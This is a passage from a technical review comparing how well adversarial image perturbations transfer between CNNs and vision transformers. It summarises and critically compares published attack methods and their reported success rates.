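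Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, perturbed images in the frequency domain. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Kim and colleagues altered the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels, and compared the attacks at equal image quality. Altering pixels worked best against ResNets, and altering phases against the ViTs and Swin-B. Except at very small distortions, the transformers were more vulnerable than the ResNets to changes in phase and magnitude.

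This is evidence that transformers are not generally robust, but it supports the claim that they rely on low frequencies. When Kim and colleagues restricted the phase changes to the highest frequencies, the attack became stronger on ResNet-50 and weaker on ViT-B. They also combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of a second. ViT-B predicted the second image's class in 33.9% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 2.0%.

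The Latent Transfer Attack is the closest thing to a transfer test of the role of frequency. Its perturbations are concentrated at low frequencies, and its lead over P2FA was largest on ViT. But it also changes several other things, so it does not isolate the effect of frequency.

### Global attention

Leaving out some linear maps, a self-attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens:

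$$x_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j , \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{ik}}} ,$$

where $Z_{ij}$ measures how well token i's query matches token j's key. If all 196 patches have equal weight, a damaged patch contributes only about 0.5% of the average. In a 3 × 3 convolution, the same damage can make up a much larger part of the result for nearby positions.

The attention weights depend on the image, however, so an attacker can change them. If all 196 patches start with equal scores and one patch's score rises by 8, its weight goes from 0.5% to 94%. Attention can then amplify a local disturbance instead of diluting it.

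Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested both possibilities on DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 of similar size and accuracy, which they trained with exactly the same recipe. They either corrupted some patches with ordinary damage such as noise or blur, or replaced a few patches with pixels optimised against the network. These are the shares of images that each network then got wrong:

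| Altered patches, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 32, ordinary corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, ordinary corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196, ordinary corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT-S is more robust than ResNet-50 to ordinary damage, but a single adversarial patch fools it twice as often. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which shifts away from ordinary damage but towards the adversarial patch. Dividing the attention scores by a temperature made DeiT more robust to these patches. In the example above, a temperature of 4 would cut the patch's attention weight from 94% to about 4%. MLP-Mixer, which splits images into patches but has no attention, was about as robust as a ResNet.

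A perturbation made on a CNN is not designed to capture a ViT's attention, so ordinary corruption may be the better comparison. But dilution can explain only part of the resistance, because it relies on undamaged patches and a transfer attack normally alters every patch. When ordinary corruption covered the whole image, DeiT-S still outperformed ResNet-50, but by 11 percentage points and no longer by a factor of two.

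### The patch grid

ViT divides an image into a grid of non-overlapping patches, so the effect of a pattern depends on where it falls within the grid. A perturbation made on a CNN is unlikely to align with that grid, because a CNN's filters slide across the image.

Gu and colleagues moved finished adversarial patches to see whether they still worked. On DeiT-S, the patches succeeded about 0.3% of the time after a shift of one pixel, but about 8% after a shift of 16 pixels, which lined them up with the next block. For the smaller DeiT-tiny, the figures were about 2.5% and 29%. On ResNet-50, the success rate never exceeded 0.5% after a shift.

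This shows that alignment matters when a pattern made for one position is used at another. Misalignment gives DeiT little protection against patterns made for the position they occupy. A patch optimised at a random position, often straddling several blocks, fooled DeiT-S 47.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% when aligned. The patterns the researchers moved were also made on DeiT, not on a CNN.

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) ran untargeted attacks between 69 ImageNet networks and measured the similarity of each pair by how well attacks transferred between them, averaged over both directions. Network type (CNN, transformer or MLP) affected this similarity most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as normalisation, the activation function or the presence of attention.

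One of the ten clusters of networks contained ViT-S with 16-pixel patches, DeiT-S and DeiT-B, along with gMLP-S and ResMLP-S24, which have no self-attention. The cluster's most characteristic feature was large, non-overlapping patches. This favours the patch grid over attention as an explanation. The earlier results for targeted attacks do too, since MLP-Mixer was usually about as hard to fool as ViT, or harder.

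### Which explanations predict that Swin is easier

The patch grid explanation gives the clearest prediction: Swin should be closer to CNNs than ViT is, because its 4-pixel patches impose a much finer grid and its stages resemble a CNN's. Hwang and colleagues' clusters fit this prediction. They group Swin-T with other networks that mostly use 4-pixel patches, including the CNN ConvNeXt-T, and separate it from ViT-S. But ResNet-50 is in a different cluster from both Swin-T and ViT-S, so the clusters do not show directly that Swin is closer to ResNet-50 than ViT is.

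The frequency explanation leads to the same prediction, but less directly. Shao and colleagues found that transformers were more sensitive to high frequencies when they had extra modules for local detail before the attention layers. Swin's small patches and local windows might have a similar effect, but their frequency test did not include Swin.

If global attention protects transformers by dilution, Swin should also be easier to fool, because it can average over only the 49 tokens in a window. For adversarial patches, however, Swin is harder to fool than transformers with global attention, and Gu and colleagues found it about as robust as CNNs. They suggest that local windows keep one patch from capturing the attention of the whole network.

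Training gives no general reason for Swin to be easier to fool. ViT is often pretrained on extra data, but DeiT's training recipe does not need it, and Luo and colleagues still found DeiT harder to fool than Swin. None of these explanations accounts for Yu and colleagues' finding that Swin-B was almost as hard to fool as ViT-B with plain attacks from ResNet-50.

### Training

A change of architecture usually brings differences in training, which can have large effects. Gu and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both used weight standardisation, a technique that rescales the filters, and one also used group normalisation. The two had almost the same accuracy on clean images, but an adversarial patch fooled the version without group normalisation 51.3% of the time and the version with it 71.1% of the time. BiT, the family of CNNs that attacks from ResNet-50 often fail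 to fool, uses both techniques.

Training affects the robustness of transformers too. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low training loss. In Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack test at the smallest perturbation limit, a ViT-B trained with SAM kept 59.8% accuracy, 20 points more than the ordinary ViT-B. That difference is almost as large as the ordinary ViT-B's lead over ConvNeXt-S, which kept 15.9%. More data did not have the same effect. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million extra images kept only 8.1%, less than a ResNeXt-50 trained without them.

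Comparisons with matched training give mixed results. Kim and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues (*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, 2021) used a common training setup and found transformers and CNNs similarly robust to adversarial attacks. Gu and colleagues, however, found that DeiT and ResNet differed greatly in their response to patches, even in matched pairs. Networks can therefore be similarly robust overall but have different weaknesses, and those differences would prevent attacks from transferring.

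Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of training and architecture on transfer itself. They report the average logarithm of the success rate, and undoing the logarithm gives these typical rates between two networks:

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Initial random weights | 69% | 67% |
| Optimiser settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |
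| Architecture (average over all 69 networks) | 15% | 15% |

They conclude that architecture matters more than training. But the 69 networks also differ in how they were trained, so the last row does not measure the effect of architecture alone. Changing only the training method cuts transfer by more than half.

Hwang and colleagues left out networks that used extra data or distillation, so neither can explain the clusters. They also chose networks of similar accuracy, but ViT-S and ResNet-50 ended up in different clusters.

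### Changing only the surrogate

Changing the surrogate while keeping the target fixed can separate the effects of their properties. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon did this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), attacking the same transformers from versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their adversarial training. The robustness parameter ε is the maximum Euclidean norm of the perturbations used in that training, and ε = 0 means ordinary training.

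The useful values of ε are very small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 lets a perturbation spread evenly over the image change each colour value by about 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 255, while the attack could change each value by up to 16. The attack ran for 300 steps with momentum, input transformations and gradient smoothing, on 1,000 images with random target classes.

The ViT in this test uses 32-pixel patches. CLIP, which here has a similar transformer as its image encoder, learned from images paired with text, and classifies an image by finding the label whose text matches it best. These are some of the targeted success rates:

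| ε of ResNet-50 | Loss | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-entropy | 9.6% | 40.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0 | Poincaré and triplet | 15.2% | 59.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 0 | Logit | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 59.4% | 78.8% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | Poincaré and triplet | 57.9% | 78.4% | 11.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | Logit | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
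| 1 | Cross-entropy | 69.3% | 69.9% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| 1 | Poincaré and triplet | 54.4% | 62.6% | 22.0% | 12.4% |
| 1 | Logit | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

With the logit loss, success on ViT rises from 3.9% to 33.4% when ε goes from 0 to 0.1. ViT's attention, patches and training stay the same, and the surrogate is still a convolutional ResNet-50, so ViT alone cannot explain the original 3.9%. Much of the difficulty came from what the ordinary ResNet-50 had learned, which shaped the patterns in its gradients.

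ViT is still harder to attack than the CNNs. At an ε of 0.1, the logit loss succeeded on at least 52.5% of images against each of the eight CNNs tested. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from ViT itself, or from how it differs from any ResNet. The best surrogate also depends on the target, since raising ε from 0.1 to 1 lowers success against DenseNet-121 but raises it against ViT and more than doubles it against CLIP.

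The loss matters less as the surrogate becomes more robust. On ViT, the logit loss is about four times as successful as cross-entropy at an ε of 0.1, but only a fifth more successful at an ε of 1, where cross-entropy is ahead on seven of the eight CNNs. One possible explanation is that a robust network is less confident in the target class, so the cross-entropy gradient concentrates less on the closest rival classes and shrinks later. Springer and colleagues did not test this explanation.

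### What slight robustness changes

Springer and colleagues think slightly robust networks learn features that all the other networks they tested also use. To check this, they chose ten photographs and perturbed 990 other images until the images' final hidden features in ResNet-50 resembled those of each photograph. They then measured the cosine similarity between the features of the perturbed images and those of the photographs in other networks.

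| Network where they measured similarity | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| EfficientNet-B4, a CNN | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

For all four networks, features transfer best from slightly robust surrogates. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network uses too few of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on. The similarity scores are less useful for comparing networks. EfficientNet-B4 scores almost as low as ViT with the ordinary surrogate, but attacks using the logit loss reached the target class about ten times as often on EfficientNet-B4 (39.6% against 3.9%).

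Other measures of similarity have not reliably predicted transfer either. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 CNNs using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks' hidden layers represent the same pairs of images as similar. Similarity seemed related to transfer for some surrogates, such as the DenseNets, but not for the ResNets, and no attack showed a consistent relationship.

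A decision tree could predict the transfer of some attacks almost exactly, but the average success rates of these attacks were all between 92% and 94% and varied little between networks, so there was little to predict. These rates are also higher than the 87% that attacks averaged on their own surrogates, which raises doubts about how Klause and Bunzel counted success.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, offer a different account, based on how quickly the surrogate's gradient changes as the image moves. If the gradient changes quickly, a direction that works near the clean image may soon stop working. Near a clean image where the loss is at a local minimum, a perturbation δ can raise it by at most about

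$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\|\delta\|^2 ,$$

where σ is the largest curvature of the loss. Adversarial training penalises this rise, so it also reduces the curvature.

As the training perturbations grew, the measured curvature fell quickly at first and then levelled off, while the angle between the surrogate's and the target's gradients slowly widened. Adversarial training with small perturbations therefore achieves most of the reduction in curvature with little loss of gradient similarity, and larger perturbations mainly make the gradients less similar.

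This seems to conflict with the claim that slightly robust networks share more features with others, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues compared gradients at given images. Springer and colleagues compared features after a long attack, in which a smoother surrogate could have helped even if its initial gradient was less similar to the target's. Zhang and colleagues also worked with CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and their main tests targeted CNNs.

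Their results suggest that adversarial training is not the only way to improve a surrogate. These are untargeted success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on ImageNette, at a limit of 8/255:

| Training of the surrogate | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.7% |
| CutMix, weaker setting | 18.1% |
| CutMix, stronger setting | 9.3% |
| Adversarial | 68.7% |
| SAM with a penalty on sensitivity to the input | 93.6% |

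Three training methods reduced transfer: CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another; mixup, which blends two images; and label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ViT's usual training may similarly limit how well attacks made on it transfer to other networks.

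## Using a transformer as the surrogate model

Attacks made on a ViT can transfer poorly because of how the ViT was trained or because the attack uses only part of what the ViT computes. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) attribute the poor transfer to the attack, since a standard attack takes its loss from the class token after the last block and ignores those from earlier blocks.

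### A classifier at every block

The DeiT models that Naseer and colleagues attacked have 12 blocks. The class token has the same length after each one, so the network's own classifier can read it at any depth. If $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the blocks and g is the final normalisation and classifier, one transformer contains n classifiers:

$$F_k(x) = g\big(f_k(\dots f_1(x))\big), \qquad \max_{x'} \sum_{k=1}^{n} L\big(F_k(x'), y\big) .$$

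Naseer and colleagues call this a self-ensemble. It resembles the auxiliary classifiers that Inkawhich and colleagues trained for each layer and class, but it covers all 1,000 classes and needs no training.

However, the classifier is trained only on the class token from the last block. After each of DeiT's first six blocks, accuracy on clean images was almost zero, so the losses from those blocks give the attack little guidance. Token refinement is meant to fix this. After each block, a small module arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, passes them through a convolutional block and averages the result. It adds this average to a linearly transformed class token and sends the sum to the classifier. Naseer and colleagues froze the original network and trained only these modules, for one pass through ImageNet.

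The table gives success rates for untargeted ten-step momentum attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The three surrogates have 5, 22 and 86 million parameters.

| Target model | Class tokens attacked | DeiT-T | DeiT-S | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Last only | 45.6% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| ResNet-152 | All | 45.6% | 49.5% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-152 | All, refined | 54.0% | 61.7% | 70.2% |
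| ResNet-152, with random resizing | Last only | 68.3% | 62.1% | 59.1% |
| ResNet-152, with random resizing | All, refined | 70.8% | 81.3% | 84.9% |
| Swin | Last only | 36.0% | 47.1% | 49.4% |
| Swin | All | 37.9% | 49.9% | 57.7% |
| Swin | All, refined | 40.1% | 56.0% | 66.7% |

Naseer and colleagues say that larger DeiT surrogates transfer worse under the standard attack. With momentum alone, the decline on ResNet-152 is less than one percentage point, and on Swin the larger surrogates transfer better. The decline is clearer on ViT-L (from 63.8% to 57.5%) and on ResNet-152 once the attack includes random resizing. In that last case, the refined self-ensemble reverses the order, so the largest surrogate transfers best.

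The self-ensemble adds almost no computing time, because the network computes the extra class tokens anyway. Attacking 5,000 images on DeiT-B took 9.3 minutes with only the last class token, 9.4 with all of them and 15.9 with refinement. One refined DeiT-B also did better on ResNet-152 than a plain ensemble of all three DeiTs, which reached 62.6%.

With DeiT-B as the surrogate, refinement improves on the self-ensemble by about 16 points on each of the four CNNs tested, but by 11 on ViT-L and 9 on Swin. The convolutional block in the refinement modules may make the surrogate behave a little more like a CNN, although Naseer and colleagues did not test this.

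Naseer and colleagues suggest averaging the patch tokens for Swin, which has no class token, but they never use Swin as a surrogate. They did try the average on MLP-Mixer, which also lacks a class token. On that model, the self-ensemble raised success against ResNet-152 from 32.7% to 49.8%, and refinement raised it to 55.3%. Swin's tokens also grow longer from stage to stage, while its classifier accepts only the final length. ResNet-50 has the same problem, so Naseer and colleagues had to add a layer after each stage to apply their method, and the gains were smaller than on DeiT-S.

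### Gradients through the attention weights

A self-attention layer gives the attacker two ways to change a token. Leaving out the class token and the division into heads, each output is a weighted sum $z' = \sum_j a_j v_j$ of the other tokens' values, and its derivative with respect to a colour value u has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial u} = \sum_j a_j \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial u} + \sum_j v_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial u} .$$

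The gradient through an attention layer has two parts. One passes through the values that the layer mixes, and the other passes through the attention weights, which set how much each value counts. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) drop the second part and call this Pay No Attention (PNA). It changes the gradient but not the network's output.

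Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two patches with values of 2 and −1. Raising one colour value in the first patch by one unit raises that patch's value by 0.5 but moves 0.2 of the attention to the second patch. The change in the patch's value contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the derivative, and the change in attention contributes −0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.6. The full derivative is therefore −0.25, but PNA keeps only the 0.35. To raise the output, an attack using the full gradient lowers the colour value and PNA raises it, even if the update uses only the gradient's sign.

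Wei and colleagues argue that attention patterns are highly specific to each model, so a perturbation that works by redirecting the surrogate's attention may have little effect on another network. To test this, they divided ViT-B's 12 attention layers into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of keeping or dropping each group's attention gradients. Transfer was worst when they kept all the gradients and best when they dropped them all.

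Their full attack has two other parts. PatchOut updates the perturbation using a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step. The other part changes the loss by adding $\lambda \|\delta\|_2$, which rewards a larger perturbation δ. These are average success rates from ViT-B without momentum:

| Parts in use | Other transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% |
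| Size term in the loss | 37.8% | 16.6% |
| PNA | 42.5% | 18.8% |
| PatchOut and size term | 48.8% | 24.6% |
| PNA and size term | 49.7% | 22.4% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 29.9% for the plain attack on transformers.) Changing the gradient path helps most, but the size term alone gives about 70% of that improvement. The size term pushes each colour value further in the direction it has already moved, so fewer steps cancel each other out.

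Momentum has a similar effect, which makes these gains look less impressive on CNNs. Against CNNs, momentum alone reached 35.6%, almost the same as all three parts without it, and using all four together reached 48.8%. Against other transformers, momentum alone reached 49.1%, well below the three parts, and adding it to them gained less than one percentage point.

Wei and colleagues also tested the self-ensemble without refinement, averaging over the surrogates ViT, PiT, CaiT and Visformer. On Inception-v3 it reached 18.4%, compared with 17.9% for the plain attack. They attribute the small gain to several of the surrogates having few class tokens or none.

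Later methods edit the gradients more selectively. Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) scales down the gradients inside each block and sets the most extreme ones to zero. Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, object that the largest gradients may belong to important features. Their Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT) multiplies these gradients by

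$$\gamma + \lambda\Big(1 - \sqrt{\Phi_l / \Phi_{l+1}}\Big) ,$$

where $\Phi_l$ is the variance of the token gradients in layer l and γ is between 0 and 1. If two neighbouring layers have equal variance, the factor is γ. If layer l has four times the variance of the next, the factor falls to γ − λ. ATT drops the attention gradients only in the deeper layers, and its version of PatchOut is more likely to discard patches that matter little to the surrogate.

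### Changing the forward pass

PNA, TGR and ATT edit the surrogate's gradients without changing its predictions. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead change the surrogate's activations, then compute the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with momentum.

The first of their two changes diversifies the attention weights. In a few chosen blocks, it multiplies the matrix of attention weights A by a random matrix M and applies softmax again:

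$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A \odot M), \qquad M_{ij} \sim U(1-d,\, 1+d) .$$

For ViT-B, d is 25, so the random factors range from −24 to 26. If a token spreads its attention evenly over all 197 tokens, each weight is about 0.005 and each product is between −0.12 and 0.13, so the second softmax leaves the weights nearly equal. But if one token has a weight of 0.9, a factor of 20 gives it almost all the attention and a factor of −20 gives it almost none. The attack therefore cannot rely on the surrogate's strongest attention links, because they may disappear at the next step.

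The second change applies momentum to the tokens. After every attention and feed-forward block, the surrogate passes on

$$\hat E_t = \eta\, \hat E_{t-1} + s\, E_t ,$$

where $E_t$ is the block's output at attack step t. With the settings for ViT-B (s = 0.8 and η = 0.3), the current output has a weight of 0.8, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that 0.072.

With ViT-B as the surrogate, the full method averaged 84.3% over 12 unseen models, 33.4 points above momentum alone. The paper's text describes this as an average over six CNNs, but its table shows that six transformers are also included. On just the CNNs, the full method reached 83.8%, against 50.2% for momentum. Diversified attention by itself reached 78.4% on the CNNs and token momentum by itself 79.6%, so their gains overlap a good deal.

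Diversifying the attention weights also shrinks the attention gradients, because the derivative of softmax is close to zero when a weight is near 0 or 1. Ren and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing methods on the same five blocks. Removing the attention gradients raised the average success rate from 50.9% to 60.6%, while diversifying the weights raised it to 80.3%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from varying what the surrogate computes.

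Other researchers have not reproduced the method's full lead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, retested it from ViT-B, and Wang and colleagues included it in their 2026 benchmark, which has no plain momentum attack from ViT:

| Target model | Attack | Ren's test | Liu's test | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
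| VGG-16 | Momentum | 57.2% | 58.4% | – |
| VGG-16 | TGR | 79.8% | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| VGG-16 | Forward refinement | 87.6% | 66.6% | 83.6% |
| PiT | Momentum | 40.4% | 40.4% | – |
| PiT | TGR | 63.8% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| PiT | Forward refinement | 73.0% | 56.2% | 54.6% |
| Swin | Momentum | 54.9% | 55.0% | – |
| Swin | TGR | 81.1% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| Swin | Forward refinement | 88.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

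The momentum figures agree to within about a point, so different images or target models probably do not explain the gap in Liu and colleagues' test. The settings are a more likely cause, because Ren and colleagues chose the blocks and other settings separately for each surrogate but ran the competing methods with their default settings. Forward refinement still beats momentum everywhere, but it falls behind TGR on PiT and Swin in both later tests.

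### Exploiting redundant computation

Transformers keep working when some of their parts are missing, because different tokens, attention heads and neurons often do similar work. Liu and colleagues use this spare capacity to vary the surrogate during the attack. Their method draws on several changes to the transformer blocks:

- It resets a random share of the attention scores to zero before softmax. This gives those tokens a neutral score and does not remove them, since $e^0 = 1$.
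- It shuffles the attention weights among a layer's heads, so that one head's weights act on another head's values.
- It adds some tokens from the clean image to those of the perturbed image.
- It averages several copies of the feed-forward network, each with different neurons switched off.

The best change may vary from block to block, so the method learns a table of probabilities during the attack. It samples changes for each block, measures the resulting loss and raises the probabilities of the more successful ones.

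The method also adds extra tokens to the input and trains them to make the surrogate harder to fool. This takes less computation than adversarially training the whole network, which it replaces. Ten tokens trained separately for each image raised average success (including on the surrogate) from 54.1% to 58.5%, and 400 raised it to 68.3%. With a shared set trained in advance, ten tokens lowered success to 21.9%, but 400 raised it to 69.8%. Adding 400 tokens roughly triples the sequence length and increases the number of attention scores about ninefold.

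Liu and colleagues attacked from ViT, PiT and Swin, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons of transformer surrogates. PGN is a general attack that looks for a region where the loss is flat and leaves the surrogate unchanged. The averages below leave out the surrogate itself:

| Surrogate | Targets | Momentum | PGN | Redundancy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Four CNNs | 49.5% | 73.3% | 84.8% |
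| ViT-B | Three transformers | 45.8% | 77.0% | 85.3% |
| PiT-B | Four CNNs | 48.3% | 75.1% | 88.1% |
| PiT-B | Three transformers | 39.7% | 75.2% | 86.4% |
| Swin-T | Four CNNs | 39.6% | 83.7% | 89.1% |
| Swin-T | Three transformers | 27.5% | 82.7% | 88.7% |

Swin is the worst surrogate with momentum but the best with either of the stronger attacks, so testing with momentum alone would have been misleading. PGN also does far better than momentum, so much of Swin's apparent weakness comes from the optimiser. With ViT-B as the surrogate, PGN beat TGR and forward refinement on all seven unseen models, although those two attacks were designed for transformers. PGN also computes more gradients per step than they do.

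### Feature and attribution objectives

In 2023, Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, replaced the ordinary gradient with integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. For a colour value $x_i$, a baseline image b (usually black) and the probability of the true class $p_y$, the contribution is

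$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_y\big(b + \xi(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\xi .$$

The attack approximates the integral with 20 images between a black image and x, then uses the sign of the result with momentum. This objective attributes the output to the pixels, so it is not a feature-level loss. It does resemble how Zhang, Wu and colleagues weight hidden features.

Ma and colleagues credit implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function have the same integrated gradients. Ordinary gradients with respect to the image also have this property, so it cannot explain an advantage over them. The formula suggests a simpler explanation. With a black baseline, $x_i - b_i$ is never negative and does not affect the sign, which leaves an average gradient over darkened copies of the image. This is close to an older input transformation called SIM.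 In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the two give nearly the same results: 52.1% for both on Inception-v3, and 44.3% against 43.5% on Swin.

With DeiT-B as the surrogate, Ma and colleagues report that their attack's success rate is 30 points higher than that of the momentum attack on CNNs and 22 points higher on transformers. It also beats the refined self-ensemble with momentum, by 11 points on CNNs and 7 on transformers. However, their attack needs 500 gradients per image (20 at each of 25 steps), and the comparison does not give each attack the same amount of computation.

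FDAP, one of the attacks in the benchmark, uses a more direct feature objective. Tokens tend to become alike in a transformer's deeper layers, which discards information, and FDAP aims to speed this up by reducing the diversity of the middle layers' features.

DSVA, another attack in the benchmark, trains a generator to change the features of two self-supervised ViTs, DINO and MAE, which were trained on images without labels. DINO's features describe the overall structure of the image, and MAE's describe local texture. Wang and colleagues present DSVA as evidence that such features help against transformers, but it reaches 89.3% on Inception-v3, 56.3% on ViT, 53.1% on Swin and 36.5% on PiT. An older generator, LTP, which maximises the feature distance in an ordinary classifier, reaches 94.1% on Swin and 69.7% on PiT. Taking the features from a ViT therefore does not by itself make a perturbation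 work better on other transformers.

### Loss or gradient path

The benchmark tests ten attacks designed for transformer surrogates. This table shows six of them, with Liu and colleagues' momentum results from ViT-B as an approximate baseline:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (baseline) | 39.4% | 58.4% | 42.2% | 40.4% | 42.0% | 55.0% |
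| FDAP | 40.4% | 66.4% | 49.8% | 42.0% | 46.2% | 51.1% |
| Refined self-ensemble | 48.9% | 82.7% | 63.8% | 41.5% | 51.1% | 66.6% |
| PNA with PatchOut | 47.3% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 55.8% | 58.7% | 64.2% |
| Forward refinement | 56.6% | 83.6% | 70.9% | 54.6% | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| ATT | 61.1% | 79.7% | 63.0% | 68.3% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
| Redundancy method | 76.8% | 90.1% | 79.1% | 80.6% | 84.1% | 92.7% |

Changing how the surrogate computes its outputs and gradients has brought larger gains than changing the loss. FDAP, which changes the loss, gains at most eight points over the baseline and loses four on Swin. ATT, which mainly changes the gradients, gains 21 to 33 points. The redundancy method gains 32 to 42 points, mostly by varying the forward pass. Its results are close to those in Liu and colleagues' own paper.

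Naseer and colleagues' method makes both kinds of change. When they transferred attacks from DeiT-B to ResNet-152, summing the loss over all the blocks gained about 10 points, and refining the surrogate's tokens gained another 16. In the benchmark, the refined version does well on VGG-16 but barely beats momentum on PiT. This may be because its convolutional modules favour CNN targets, but the benchmark used a separately trained surrogate for this method, which may also have affected the result.

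These comparisons leave out most losses tested on CNNs. None combines the relative loss or FIA's feature weights with PNA or a randomised forward pass, and all use untargeted attacks. The loss matters more in targeted attacks, so the advantage of changing the surrogate may be smaller there.

Attacks can also fool transformers without a transformer surrogate. In the same benchmark, OPS with ResNet-50 as the surrogate did better against PiT and Swin than any of the attacks that used ViT.
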